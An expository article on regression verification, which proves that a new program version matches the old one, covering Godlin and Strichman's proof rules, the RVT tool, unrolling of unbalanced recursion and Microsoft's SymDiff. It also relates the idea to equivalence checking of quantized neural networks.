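# From program regression verification to neural network equivalence checking

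## Comparing a new version with an old one

Regression verification means proving that a new version of a program gives the same outputs as the version it replaces. Programmers often change working code to speed it up, tidy it or fix a fault, and most of those changes should not affect anything else the program does. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, proposed ruling out regressions by proof, with the old version as the standard for the new one. Since about 2020, researchers have asked the same question about neural networks, where the new version is typically a compressed or retrained copy of a network already in use.

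Regressions are not rare. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of major operating systems, which found that 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes issued after release were wrong.

### One changed line and one rounded network

Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, in *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, use a program that reads a whole number i and outputs i if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer then edits an early line so that the program first adds 1 to i. For negative inputs, both versions output 0. For positive inputs, the new version outputs i + 1 instead of i, which may well be what the programmer wanted. When i is 0, the new version outputs 1 instead of 0, which may be a mistake.

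Now take a small neural network. A feed-forward ReLU network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by alternating two operations. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, and it then applies max(0, x) to every entry, so that negative entries become zero. (ReLU, for "rectified linear unit", is the name of the function max(0, x).) Each entry belongs to one neuron. The next layer does the same to the result, and the last layer usually only multiplies. Real networks also add a constant at each neuron, which the example here leaves out. Engineers often round the weights of a trained network to save memory and time, a step they call quantization. With two inputs a and b, two neurons and whole-number rounding, the two versions might be:

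```
original:  max(0, 1.1a - 0.9b) + max(0, 0.2a + 0.9b)
rounded:   max(0, a - b) + max(0, b)
```

Both networks output exactly 2 on the input a = 1, b = 2. On a = 2, b = 1, the original outputs 2.6 and the rounded one outputs 2.

A ReLU neuron computes max(0, x). It is active when x is positive, and then it outputs x. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The neuron's phase is whether it is active or inactive, which depends on the network's input. For a = 1, b = 1.1, the first neuron's x is 0.11 in the original network and −0.1 in the rounded one, so the neuron is active only in the original.

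Once the phases are fixed, every max(0, x) disappears and the network is a plain weighted sum, so a network this small is easy to check by hand. Let a and b range from 0 to 2. The second neuron never receives a negative number in either version. Where b is smaller than a, the first neuron is active in both versions. The original outputs 1.3a and the rounded network outputs a, so the gap is 0.3a, which is at most 0.6. For somewhat larger b, the first neuron is active only in the original, and for still larger b, it is active in neither version. The gap stays below 0.6 in both regions. So the two networks are not equal on this square, but their outputs never differ by more than 0.6. A network with a thousand ReLU neurons has up to 2^1000 combinations of phases, which is too many to check one at a time.

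The program with the changed line is a one-neuron network whose old version computes max(0, i) and whose new version computes max(0, i + 1). At i = 0 the versions take different branches, much as the first neuron above has different phases on a = 1, b = 1.1. Böhme and colleagues were writing about programs, and a later reader drew this comparison to neural networks.

### Why testing and ordinary verification leave the question open

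Most programmers would check either change by regression testing, which means running both versions on a fixed set of inputs and comparing the outputs. Strichman and Godlin describe this as reasoning by induction. Someone checks the first version while it is still very simple, and each later version only has to match the one before it. When the outputs differ, a person decides whether the difference is a bug or an intended change. The method is popular largely because it requires neither a formal description of the program nor a deep understanding of the code.

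Testing can miss differences on inputs that nobody tried. Böhme and colleagues point out that the two tests i = −1 and i = 1 run every path through both versions of their program, and even reveal a difference at 1. A programmer who expected that difference would approve it and never check 0, the only input on which the versions take different branches. For the rounded network, a test at a = 1, b = 2 finds perfect agreement, but only by coincidence. Testing every input would take too long. Even two 32-bit integers allow about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need nearly 600 years.

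Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) note in *Automating Regression Verification* that tests can check things that a proof of equal outputs cannot, such as how fast a program runs and how it interacts with the software and hardware beneath it. They expect regression verification to supplement testing rather than replace it.

In ordinary program verification, a tool tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, on every input. Somebody has to write that specification, and Strichman and Godlin thought it unrealistic to expect programmers of industrial software to go beyond simple assertions, since describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it. Two decades of better tools have not changed this much. Charalambous and colleagues report in 2026 that even safety-critical code rarely has machine-checkable specifications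 for its individual functions. Specifications are, if anything, harder to write for neural networks. People train a network to recognize a handwritten 7 because nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show one.

### The old version as the specification

An old version of a program that people have used for years is a kind of executable specification, since it gives an output for every input on which it terminates. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman (2013) give three reasons to think that proving two similar versions equivalent can be easier in practice than verifying a program against a written specification.

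The first is that nobody has to specify what the program should do. This also lets programmers check that two versions agree under certain conditions only. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) gives the example of a programmer who adds a flag that changes a program's results and wants to prove that nothing changes while the flag is off. Writing a full specification of the program would be far too much work for that question.

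Their second reason is that the problem can be split into smaller ones. Two successive versions mostly consist of the same functions, so a tool can pair each function with its counterpart and compare the pairs one at a time. Under the rules in the 2008 article, the size of each proof task grows with the size of two procedures, not with the size of the whole program. Hardware engineers had similarly found that, in practice, it is easier to check that two circuits are equivalent than to check one circuit against a list of properties. Felsing and colleagues go further and say that the effort depends mainly on the difference between the versions and hardly on their overall size. This describes local edits fairly well, but it is less accurate when the edit is in a function that much of the program relies on, because every function that calls the edited one, directly or through others, may now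 behave differently too. Strichman and Godlin list this spread of changes as one of the complications of their own method.

The third reason concerns loops and recursion, usually the hardest part of a proof. To reason about a loop that may run any number of times, a tool needs an invariant, a statement that stays true after every round. Suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n. To prove that the result is n(n + 1)/2, the tool has to discover that the running total after k rounds is k(k + 1)/2. For more complicated loops, such invariants are hard to find automatically. To compare the loop with a copy of itself, the tool needs only the invariant that the variables of the two loops are equal after every round. This holds whatever the loop computes, as Felsing and colleagues point out, so the tool doesn't have to discover it. Godlin and Strichman claim that this invariant suffices "in most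 practical cases", which leaves out loops that a programmer has reorganized. Strichman had listed only the first two reasons in *Regression Verification*, a talk he gave at a conference in 2009.

All of this concerns practice; in theory, both problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle them for every program or every pair of programs. The usual goal is therefore partial equivalence, which means that two programs given equal inputs return equal outputs if both terminate. Even this is undecidable. Böhme and colleagues observe that, in practice, Godlin and Strichman's procedure can also take very long or run out of memory when the versions differ, and that a run that stops early gives no guarantee about any input.

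### Faults that survive the proof

A proof that two versions are equivalent does not show that either is correct. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) acknowledge in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that this notion of correctness is weaker than in ordinary verification, since the old version may have had the same problems as the new one. If the old program crashes on an empty file, a proof of equivalence shows that the new one does too. If the original network mistakes a certain stop sign for a speed limit sign, a rounded network that provably makes the same choices will make the same mistake. Good properties also carry over, so a user who has already proved something about the old version's outputs need not prove it again for the new one.

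The opposite case, where a change is meant to alter the output, causes more trouble day to day because many changes are repairs. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that should shrink a box by a fixed margin on both sides but leaves the height unchanged. The new version shrinks the height as well, and a check for full equivalence reports this fix as a difference. They propose comparing only the behaviour that matters to the rest of the program. For example, a caller that reads only the box's width gets the same answer from both versions. They also let the new version differ wherever the old one violated a stated property. Both approaches require someone to specify which behaviour to keep, which brings back a little of the specification problem.

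Without such a restriction, a person has to judge each reported difference. Strichman and Godlin saw early that this does not scale, because a single change can produce exponentially many differing examples. They planned to let users describe the allowed changes symbolically.

### The vocabulary of the proofs

The methods for programs and those for networks share a few terms, and the program with the changed line can illustrate most of them.

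Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of values and records the condition and result of each path. With the symbol i as input, the old version has two paths. It outputs 0 if i ≤ 0, and i if i > 0. The new version also has two paths. It outputs 0 if i + 1 ≤ 0, and i + 1 if i + 1 > 0. These four cases describe what both versions do on infinitely many inputs.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and functions can be satisfied. Given "i ≤ 0 and i + 1 > 0" over the whole numbers, it returns i = 0, the input that the two tests missed. Given "i < 0 and the outputs differ", it reports that no solution exists, which proves that the versions agree on every negative number. Equivalence checkers mostly use solvers in this second way, to try to prove that no input makes the versions' outputs differ.

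An uninterpreted function is a function symbol about which a tool assumes only that equal arguments give equal results. If U is such a symbol, the tool can conclude that U(a + b) = U(b + a), but not that U(2) = 4, even if U replaces a function that squares its argument. When both versions call the same long function, the tool can replace both calls with U and ignore the function's code. Strichman and Godlin present their use of uninterpreted functions as an extension of a method by the logician Wilhelm Ackermann, adapted to functions that also change global variables.

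An over-approximation is a computed set that contains every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. In *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, Veitsman (2016) takes a function that returns only −1, 0, 4 or 5 and describes its results by the interval from −1 to 5. The interval includes 1, 2 and 3, which the function never returns, but it is much easier to handle than a list of cases. An uninterpreted function is a far coarser over-approximation, since it allows any result as long as equal arguments give the same one. Methods that bound the difference between two networks rely on similar intervals.

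A method for proving equivalence is sound if it never declares two versions equivalent when they are not, and complete if it proves equivalence whenever they are. Treating passed tests as a proof is unsound. For example, testing only the input a = 1, b = 2 would wrongly declare the rounded network equivalent to the original. Over-approximation is sound because if the enlarged set of behaviours contains no difference, the real programs have none. However, a difference it finds may come from a value that the program can never produce. Since equivalence is undecidable in general, no method can be both sound and complete, and Strichman and Godlin chose to give up completeness.

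In *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, Strichman and Veitsman illustrate a limitation of the standard proof rule for recursive functions with two ways of computing a factorial. One returns 1 when n ≤ 1, the other when n ≤ 0, and otherwise each multiplies n by its own result for n − 1. The two versions agree on every input, but the rule can't prove it because it replaces both recursive calls with the same uninterpreted function U. At n = 1, the first version then returns 1 and the second returns 1 × U(0), which could be any number.

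## How regression verification proves two recursive functions equal

The proof rule that fails on the two factorials works on many everyday edits, and regression verification for C programs is based on it. Before stating the rule in 2008, Godlin and Strichman distinguished six relations that people may mean by program equivalence.

### Six notions of equivalence

- **Partial equivalence:** on equal inputs, if both programs terminate, they return equal outputs.
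- **Mutual termination:** on equal inputs, one program terminates exactly when the other does.
- **Reactive equivalence:** if both programs read the same sequence of inputs, they write the same sequence of outputs. This notion suits programs such as operating systems, which read and write as they run and may never stop.
- **k-equivalence:** on equal inputs, the outputs are equal in all runs where no loop goes round more than k times and no recursion goes deeper than k.
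- **Total equivalence:** the programs are partially equivalent and both terminate.
- **Full equivalence:** the programs are partially equivalent and mutually terminating.

Most tools aim at partial equivalence, which is weaker than it sounds. Consider two versions of a function:

```
old(n):  return 0
new(n):  call new(n), then return 0
```

The new version calls itself forever, so it never returns. Partial equivalence only concerns inputs on which both versions return, and there are none here, so the two versions are partially equivalent. By the same reasoning, a function that never returns is partially equivalent to every function.

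If a team proves only partial equivalence between each release and the next, it can't combine those proofs into one about the first and last versions. Suppose version 1 always returns 0, version 2 never returns, and version 3 always returns 7. Each version is partially equivalent to the one before it, yet versions 1 and 3 disagree on every input. Proofs of full equivalence do combine, because a version that hangs on some input is fully equivalent only to versions that also hang on it.

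### Why no tool can answer every case

No algorithm can decide partial equivalence for every pair of programs, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To decide whether a program P halts, it could compare a program A that returns 0 immediately with a program B that runs P and then returns 1. If P halts, B returns 1 where A returns 0, so the two are not partially equivalent. If P runs forever, B never returns, so they are partially equivalent. Mutual termination is undecidable for a similar reason, since A and B mutually terminate exactly when P halts.

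Godlin and Strichman note that only k-equivalence is decidable among the six notions, and only if every variable has finitely many possible values. The bound k then leaves a finite number of runs, which a tool called a bounded model checker can examine by translating them all into one logical formula. However, a check with k = 10 doesn't cover a loop that repeats eleven times.

Although equivalence is undecidable, a method can still work on most of the pairs programmers actually write. Godlin and Strichman turn a question about runs of any length into a few questions about code with no loops or recursion, where the bound k no longer cuts any run short.

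### Replacing the recursive calls

Here are two versions of a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The programmer has only swapped the two sides of the addition.

```
sum_old(n):  if n <= 1 return n
             return n + sum_old(n - 1)

sum_new(n):  if n <= 1 return n
             return sum_new(n - 1) + n
```

Godlin built a tool for C programs, the Regression Verification Tool (RVT), which would compare these versions in four steps.

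First, RVT turns every loop into a recursive function. For example, a loop that runs while i ≤ n, adding i to total and then incrementing i, becomes a function of i, total and n. The function returns total if i > n, and otherwise calls itself on i + 1, total + i and n. Recursion is then the only way for a run to become arbitrarily long, so a single proof rule covers loops as well. The two sums contain no loops, so this step doesn't change them.

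Second, the tool pairs each function with its counterpart in the other version. In the 2008 article, the two functions in a pair must take the same number of arguments and return the same number of results. If a function has no counterpart, the tool can inline it, which means copying its code into the functions that call it.

Third, RVT replaces the recursive calls in both functions with calls to the same uninterpreted function U. The bodies become:

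```
old body:  if n <= 1 return n, otherwise n + U(n - 1)
new body:  if n <= 1 return n, otherwise U(n - 1) + n
```

Fourth, RVT writes a small program that runs both bodies on an arbitrary n and asserts that the results are equal. It passes this program to CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Since the bodies contain no loops or recursion, CBMC's answer covers every possible run.

For n ≤ 1, both bodies return n. For larger n, both call U(n − 1), which returns the same number r in each because the argument is the same. CBMC then only has to confirm that n + r = r + n.

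### Induction on the depth of the calls

The third step looks circular. By using one symbol for both recursive calls, the tool assumes that sum_old and sum_new return equal results, which is what it is supposed to prove.

Tony Hoare addressed the same difficulty in 1971 with a rule for proving properties of a single recursive procedure. Suppose we want to prove that if a condition p holds before a call, a condition q holds after it. Under Hoare's rule, we can assume this about the recursive calls inside the procedure's body while we prove it for the whole body. Sayedoff and Strichman describe the rule for two functions as an application of the same principle. Here p is always that the inputs are equal and q is always that the outputs are equal, so nobody has to devise new conditions for each pair of functions.

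The assumption is justified by induction because it concerns only shallower runs. When n is 1 or less, neither sum makes a recursive call, and the check has already shown that both return n. When n is 2, both functions call themselves on 1. Those calls return equal results, so the uninterpreted function U can represent both. CBMC has checked that the bodies agree for every possible U, including one that matches the real calls, so the results for 2 are equal. The same reasoning then shows that the results for 3 are equal, and so on.

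Godlin and Strichman prove the general case in the same way. They represent each run as a tree of calls and argue by induction on the depth of the tree. The induction requires every tree to have a finite depth, so the rule establishes only partial equivalence. For example, the function that calls itself forever passes the check, because its body after the replacement is "call U(n), then return 0" and the old body is "return 0". This result is correct for partial equivalence, even though the new function never returns.

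### Proving that both versions stop

To catch the hanging version, Godlin and Strichman add a rule for mutual termination. For paired functions already known to be partially equivalent, the rule requires each function to make its recursive calls under the same conditions as its counterpart and with the same arguments. The two sums meet these requirements because both call themselves exactly when n > 1 and pass n − 1. The hanging function does not, because it always makes a recursive call and the old version never does.

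Proving that a single program terminates usually requires a quantity that shrinks with every call and can't shrink forever. The rule for mutual termination doesn't require one. If one run stopped and the other went on forever, the endless run would have to make a call that the other did not, which the rule's conditions exclude.

Godlin and Strichman demonstrate both rules on two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. One version calls itself if its second argument b is not 0, passing on b and the remainder of a divided by b. The other makes the same call if its second argument is greater than 0. For non-negative numbers, the two conditions are equivalent, so the versions return the same results and terminate on the same inputs. If the second argument could be −1, the first version would call itself and the second would stop, so the proof would fail.

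A third rule covers reactive programs. It requires paired procedures to produce equal results, read the same number of inputs, and make their calls and write their outputs in the same order with the same values. Its conditions imply those of the other two rules.

### Edits that defeat the rule

Sayedoff and Strichman call two recursive functions "in sync" if, on every input, both make recursive calls with the same set of arguments or neither makes any. They report that the basic rule usually succeeds on in-sync functions and usually fails on others.

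For example, a programmer might speed up the sum by handling two numbers per call:

```
sum_two(n):  if n <= 1 return n
             return n + (n - 1) + sum_two(n - 2)
```

This computes the same sum as sum_old. At n = 3, the check compares 3 + 2 + U(1) with 3 + U(2). No constraint relates U(1) to U(2), so the solver may set both to 0 and report that one version returns 5 and the other 3. Both actually return 6, so the reported difference comes only from the over-approximation.

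The rule can also fail to prove two equal functions equal when they are in sync. In an example from Godlin and Strichman, the new version of a sum adds n to the result of the recursive call only if that result is not negative. The result is never negative, so the extra condition changes nothing. But U can return any number, and when it returns a negative number, the two bodies give different results.

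Veitsman addresses this kind of failure by restricting what U may return. The method first assumes that the recursive call can return any number and computes the range of results the function could then produce. It then assumes that the call returns a value in this range and recomputes, repeating until the range stops changing. For example, suppose one function returns 1 if n ≤ 0, 2 if its own result for n − 1 is negative, and 5 otherwise, while the new version returns 4 instead of 2. The first pass shows that neither function can return a negative number, so the branches that return 2 and 4 never run. The check passes once U can return only the computed values.

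This would not help with Godlin and Strichman's sum. If the recursive call may return any number, n plus that number may also be any number, so the range never narrows. Proving that the sum is never negative requires induction from the base case, whereas Veitsman's computation starts from the full range.

Godlin and Strichman say that, as a rule of thumb, their rules can handle any change that stays within one procedure and doesn't move code between rounds of a loop or recursion. They compared the rules against a standard list of refactorings, which are edits meant to restructure code without changing what it does. The rules cover removing a double negative, naming an intermediate value and replacing a loop with recursion, among others. If the tool can also inline code, it can handle moving part of a function into a new function. It can't handle splitting one loop into two, because one recursive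 function then has two counterparts.

### Unrolling one side

In 2016, Strichman and Veitsman proposed a remedy for pairs like sum_old and sum_two. The natural first step is to unroll sum_old by copying its body into itself, so that it also handles two numbers before the next recursive call. The unrolled function computes n + (n − 1) + sum_old(n − 2). At n = 8, both bodies then give 8 + 7 + U(6).

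But unrolling creates a new mismatch at n = 2. The unrolled sum_old returns 2 + 1, because its inner copy receives 1 and returns it. The body of sum_two returns 2 + 1 + U(0), where U(0) could be any number. The two factorial functions have the same problem at n = 1.

Strichman and Veitsman therefore divide the inputs into two sets and check each differently. The first contains every input on which at least one function, after unrolling, finishes without another recursive call. For the sums, these are the inputs up to 2. For this set, the tool keeps the real recursive calls instead of replacing them with U and follows them until no run can go deeper. At n = 2, sum_two calls itself on 0, gets 0 back and returns 3, just as sum_old does. On all remaining inputs, both functions make a recursive call, so the tool uses U as before. For n ≥ 3, both bodies give n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2). Since the two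 sets cover all inputs, the functions are partially equivalent if both checks pass.

Dividing the inputs is enough to prove the two factorial functions equal, without unrolling. One version returns without a recursive call when n ≤ 1, and the other when n ≤ 0. For n ≤ 1, the tool checks both versions with real recursive calls and finds that they return 1. For n ≥ 2, both return n × U(n − 1).

In this version of RVT, the user had to say how many times to unroll each function. The check with real calls could also take many rounds. In Veitsman's example, one version of a factorial function has an added line that returns 3,628,800 immediately when n = 10. This puts 10 in the set of inputs that need real calls, so the tool has to follow the other version's recursion down ten levels.

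Rêve, the tool by Felsing and colleagues, can handle this example with less work. When a proof fails on some input, Rêve runs both programs on that input. If the outputs agree, it excludes the input and tries the proof again, so here it would exclude n = 10 and succeed. Veitsman's method does better when the exceptional inputs come in long blocks. In the thesis's example, two factorial functions both multiply four numbers per call, but one returns results directly for n up to 4 and the other for n up to 8.

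Veitsman also claims in the thesis abstract that no existing equivalence checker, including Rêve, could prove pairs with different base cases or different steps. This claim is too strong, because the thesis itself explains how Rêve proves the two factorials equivalent. Sayedoff and Strichman also later wrote that Felsing and colleagues had considered unbalanced recursion, but had supplied the unrolling by hand.

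### Finding the unrolling automatically

Sayedoff and Strichman removed the need for the user to supply the unrolling and extended the method to functions that make several recursive calls. Their main example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The usual function adds its results for n − 1 and n − 2, while the other version adds its result for n − 2 twice and its result for n − 3 once. The two versions therefore call themselves on different inputs. If RVT unrolls only the call on n − 1 in the usual function, both versions call themselves on n − 2 and n − 3.

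To find such an unrolling, RVT generates another small program for CBMC. At each recursive call, this program lets CBMC either go one level deeper or record the argument and stop. It then asserts that the arguments recorded for the two functions are different. CBMC searches for a violation of this assertion, and any it finds gives an unrolling that makes the arguments match.

Although CBMC finds the match for one particular input, an unsuitable unrolling can't make RVT accept two functions that differ. Unrolling never changes what a function computes, and RVT still has to prove the unrolled functions equivalent on all inputs. If the unrolling is unsuitable, that proof can fail.

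A function may also take different paths for different inputs, such as one for even n and one for odd n, and each path may need its own unrolling. RVT therefore divides the inputs according to the paths they follow in the two functions, then searches for an unrolling for each combination of paths that can occur.

For the inputs that need real recursive calls, Sayedoff and Strichman use symbolic execution instead of CBMC. If each body makes two recursive calls and the tool follows them k levels down, there are about 2^k calls, and CBMC would put them all into one formula. Symbolic execution examines one path at a time, and the formula for each path grows only in proportion to k. The number of paths can still grow exponentially, but the worst case is better.

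Some pairs remain out of reach:

- If one function adds up an array from the front and the other from the back, no amount of unrolling makes their recursive calls match.
- One version of Fibonacci computes its results for n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 every time but uses only some of them, depending on whether n is even. The unused calls have no counterparts in the usual function, so RVT finds no unrolling.
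- Two ways of computing the entries of Pascal's triangle make the check with real calls too long. Near the triangle's edge, one recursive call stops at once, but the other can continue for as many levels as the triangle has rows. KLEE, the symbolic execution engine, timed out on this pair.

### From pairs of functions to whole programs

RVT builds a call graph for each version of the program, with an arrow from every function to each function it calls. It groups functions that call each other in a cycle, so that the graph of groups has no cycles. RVT can then start with the functions that call nothing else and work upwards. Whenever it proves a pair of functions equivalent, it replaces all later calls to either one with the same uninterpreted function.

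Veitsman illustrates the pass with a made-up program. The old version has functions f1 to f6, and the new version has f1′ to f7′. If every check succeeds, RVT proceeds like this:

| Order | Pair | What RVT does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3, f3′ | Marks them equivalent because their code is identical |
| 2 | f4, f4′ | Marks them equivalent for the same reason |
| 3 | f6, f6′ | Proves them equivalent |
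| 4 | f2, f2′ | Replaces the calls to f3 and f4 with uninterpreted functions, copies f7′ into f2′ because it has no counterpart, and proves the pair equivalent |
| 5 | f5, f5′ | Replaces the calls to f6 and the recursive calls, and proves the pair equivalent |
| 6 | f1, f1′ | Replaces all calls and proves the pair equivalent |

When the tool reaches f1, the solver no longer sees the code of any other function.

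For a group of mutually recursive functions, the tool replaces every call within the group and checks the pairs one at a time. Each check assumes that the other pairs in the group are equivalent, so if one fails, none of the pairs is proven equivalent.

If RVT can't prove that two versions of a helper function are equivalent, it can't give them a common symbol in the functions that call them, because this would assume something unproved. The helper's code can still be inlined into its callers, as with f7′, and the callers may turn out to be equivalent. Suppose the new helper returns x + 1 instead of x, and its only caller now subtracts 1. A check that includes the helpers' code can prove that the callers are equivalent even though the helpers differ. Inlining doesn't work for a recursive helper, because each copy of its code brings in another recursive call. RVT then tends to be unable to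 prove equivalence for any function that depends on the helper.

Sometimes two functions differ only on inputs that they never receive. In one of Veitsman's examples, two functions return different results only at n = 1, but the main program calls them only with n > 1. A comparison on all inputs correctly reports a difference, even though users would never see it. To avoid this, Veitsman computes the range of return values separately for each place where the program calls the function. In this example, those ranges exclude the negative results that cause the difference.

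Even if RVT can't prove that two whole programs are equivalent, it can report which pairs of functions are. A programmer who meant to change one function can look for pairs that are unexpectedly missing from the list. The functions in a missing pair may differ, or they may be equivalent but RVT couldn't prove it.

### What RVT has proved

When Godlin and Strichman published the rules in 2008, they reported that their tool, RVT, had proved the equivalence of "several non-trivial programs". They didn't name the programs or give their sizes or running times. RVT did not yet support various features of C, and they left open how many real changes between versions it could handle. Strichman's 2009 talk about the work mentions "some nontrivial programs", also without details. These reports show that the method can run automatically on C code, but not how large a program it can handle.

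Godlin and Strichman reported that the formulas were usually easy for CBMC to check, and that the difficulty depended more on the operations in the code than on its length. Even a very short program is hard to reason about if it multiplies two integer variables.

The later experiments are easier to assess because the examples are public, but the functions are tiny, most under twenty lines. Veitsman gave the factorials and the sums to SeaHorn, HSF(C) and Automizer, three general verification tools that had done well on recursive programs in a recent competition. None of them could prove either pair equivalent. Sayedoff and Strichman ran a similar test in 2022 on CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer, which had done well in that year's competition. Both failed on the Fibonacci examples, as did Rêve. As far as Sayedoff and Strichman knew, RVT was the only tool that could prove such pairs.

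The general tools received a program that runs both functions and asserts that their results are equal. This is a valid way to pose the problem, but it doesn't specify which calls correspond, so the tools have to work out how the two recursions are related. Their failures support the idea that pairing the functions makes the proof easier. The failures show little about everyday programming, since the researchers chose these examples to show what the new rules could do. Neither the thesis nor the 2022 article measures how often real edits put two functions out of sync.

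### Recent additions

Under the basic rule, a tool may assume only that two paired functions return equal results when given equal arguments. Microsoft's SymDiff lets users state any relation between the inputs and outputs of the two functions, for example that the new function's result is never smaller than the old one's, though someone has to think of a useful relation.

In their 2026 method, Charalambous and colleagues use a large language model for this job. The model infers partial contracts, which describe only some of what a function does. The researchers present the method as sound, which means that a bad contract may cause a proof to fail but must never lead the tool to accept a change that affects the behaviour being compared. RVT's search for an unrolling is similar, in that CBMC produces a candidate that may not work and a separate proof determines whether it does.

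Other researchers have tried to save work by reusing information a verifier computed for the old version. In one such technique, called precision reuse, the verifier starts with the level of detail that sufficed for the previous version instead of working it out again. A 2026 study by Jakobs and Somorjai re-examines this technique. It is listed in *Publications about Regression Verification* by SoSy-Lab, a software verification group in Munich.

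*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes a method that also starts from the previous version of a program. It finds where an edit has changed the program's parse tree, which shows how its statements and expressions fit together, and uses those changes to decide what to verify again. Because the method does not check whether the two versions are equivalent, it can handle an edit that is meant to change the program's output, for which an equivalence proof would fail. However, someone has to write down the properties that the program should have.

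## How SymDiff relates two programs by contracts

SymDiff, a Microsoft tool, lets users state their own relation between two paired functions. Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *SymDiff* as a tool that checks two programs for equivalence and displays the differences in their behaviour. Much of the research around it concerns relations weaker than equality, because its developers concluded that most edits to real programs change how procedures behave.

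### One formula for each pair of procedures

SymDiff works on programs in Boogie, a small language designed for verification tools, so a translator first converts each version into Boogie. The language has only a few kinds of statement, such as assignments, jumps, procedure calls and assertions. Translators exist for C, C# and x86 machine code, among others, so SymDiff doesn't depend on the source language. The translation from C represents pointers as integers and memory as arrays that map each address to its contents.

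SymDiff then pairs the procedures of the two versions and writes a third procedure for each pair:

```
compare(i, i'):
    o  := old(i)
    o' := new(i')
    check: if i = i' and the global variables start equal,
           then o = o' and the global variables end equal
```

The Boogie verifier turns this procedure into one logical formula. It gives a variable a new name at every assignment, so i := i + 1 becomes the equation i1 = i0 + 1. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for values that satisfy all the equations but violate the check. For the program with the changed line, Z3 could return i = 0. SymDiff shows such an input as a trace through both source files, with the values of expressions along the way. If no such values exist, the two procedures are partially equivalent.

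When procedures call other procedures, SymDiff's equivalence check works much like RVT's and can report the same kind of false difference. *Differential and cross-version program verification* (Lahiri, 2015) lists Godlin and Strichman's method among the earlier sound solutions.

### Comparing the output of a compiler

The .NET compiler normally translates programs into machine code on the user's computer, so upgrading the compiler could break software that is already installed. Hawblitzel, Lahiri and colleagues (2013), in *Will You Still Compile Me Tomorrow?*, used SymDiff to compare the machine code that different versions of this compiler produced from the same methods (.NET's term for procedures). The versions were a month apart over seven months, came from two development branches, and targeted x86 and ARM processors. For every comparison, they randomly sampled 100 methods from each of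 16 test programs.

This produced 29,300 pairs, and the tool reported an average of 2.2% of them as different. The rate was low largely because the compiler's output changed so little. About 90% of the x86 pairs had the same instructions once the researchers replaced numerical addresses with names, so even a text comparison would have flagged fewer than 10%. SymDiff contributed more on ARM, where fewer than 70% of the pairs were identical. The rate was much higher when the two pieces of code had less in common, at about 19% for optimized against unoptimized code from the same compiler version and 29% for x86 against ARM code.

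The results are not strict proofs, because the researchers made two simplifications. They treated machine integers as unbounded whole numbers to keep Z3 fast enough, and they followed each loop for only two iterations, which was easier to implement than finding loop invariants. To measure the effect of these simplifications, they altered one random instruction in one member of each of 630 pairs. The tool reported 69 of the pairs as equivalent. Inspection showed that 50 of these were equivalent, because the altered instruction did not affect the result. In the other 19, or 3% of all the pairs, the tool had missed a fault.

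The compiler's test team ran the tool on more than 500,000 methods and found 12 bugs that extensive testing had missed, six affecting correctness and six affecting speed. At this scale, a false alarm rate of 1% or 2% still produces thousands of reports, and the team mainly wanted a way to group them by cause. In *Automatic Rootcausing for Program Equivalence Failures in Binaries*, Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel look for the earliest pair of assignments, one in each program, where using the first program's value in the second makes the two programs equivalent. They found such a pair in 34 of 46 test cases from one comparison and in 12 of 15 small cases from another.

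### Why edited procedures seldom stay equal

It is reasonable to require two translations of the same source code to be equivalent, but less reasonable when the source itself changes. Lahiri observes in *Differential program verification* that procedure-level equivalence "rarely holds" after bug fixes, new features or refactoring. Bug fixes and new features are supposed to change results, and refactoring can change what a helper procedure does even if the whole program behaves as before.

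Lahiri's slides give no count, but *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that allows a rough check. It compared the Windows Vista and Windows 7 versions of seven sample device drivers, about 8,000 lines of code in all. The text of 31 procedures had changed, and SymDiff failed to prove 15 of these equivalent, so it succeeded on about half. That is more than "rarely" suggests, although SymDiff again followed loops for only two rounds. A failed proof doesn't establish that two procedures differ, but a programmer still has to review the unproved edits by hand.

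### Equality under a condition

Conditional equivalence weakens equality by requiring two versions to return equal outputs only on inputs that satisfy a stated condition. Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010) proposed it in *Conditional equivalence* for bug fixes and new features, which usually leave the program's behaviour unchanged on many inputs.

*Mutual Summaries* (Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues) gives the example of a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions by calling itself on both sides of each plus or minus sign. The new version takes an extra flag argument, isU, that switches it to unsigned arithmetic. The two versions should agree whenever isU is false.

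A shared uninterpreted function U works badly here because the new function has an argument, the flag isU, that the old one lacks. If U takes only the expression, the tool wrongly treats the flag as having no effect. If U takes both arguments, someone has to choose a flag value for calls to the old function. Hawblitzel and colleagues avoid the problem by stating directly that the results are equal if the expressions are equal and isU is false.

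The programmer doesn't always have to supply the condition. Kawaguchi and colleagues also describe a procedure that searches for one, which they tried on medium-sized C programs. Trostanetski, Grumberg and Kroening later described an analysis that characterizes the starting states that lead two versions to different final states and those that lead them to the same one (*Modular Demand-Driven Analysis of Semantic Difference for Program Versions*, 2017).

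Conditional equivalence is useful when a change should preserve a program's behavior on most inputs, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the condition. For example, a repair can replace one wrong answer with another, and the two versions will still be equivalent on every input that the old version handled correctly.

### A contract over both procedures

The statement about isU is an example of a mutual summary. An ordinary contract relates one procedure's inputs to its outputs, while a mutual summary is a formula over the inputs and outputs of two procedures, including the global variables before and after each run. The procedures satisfy it if it holds for every pair of terminating runs.

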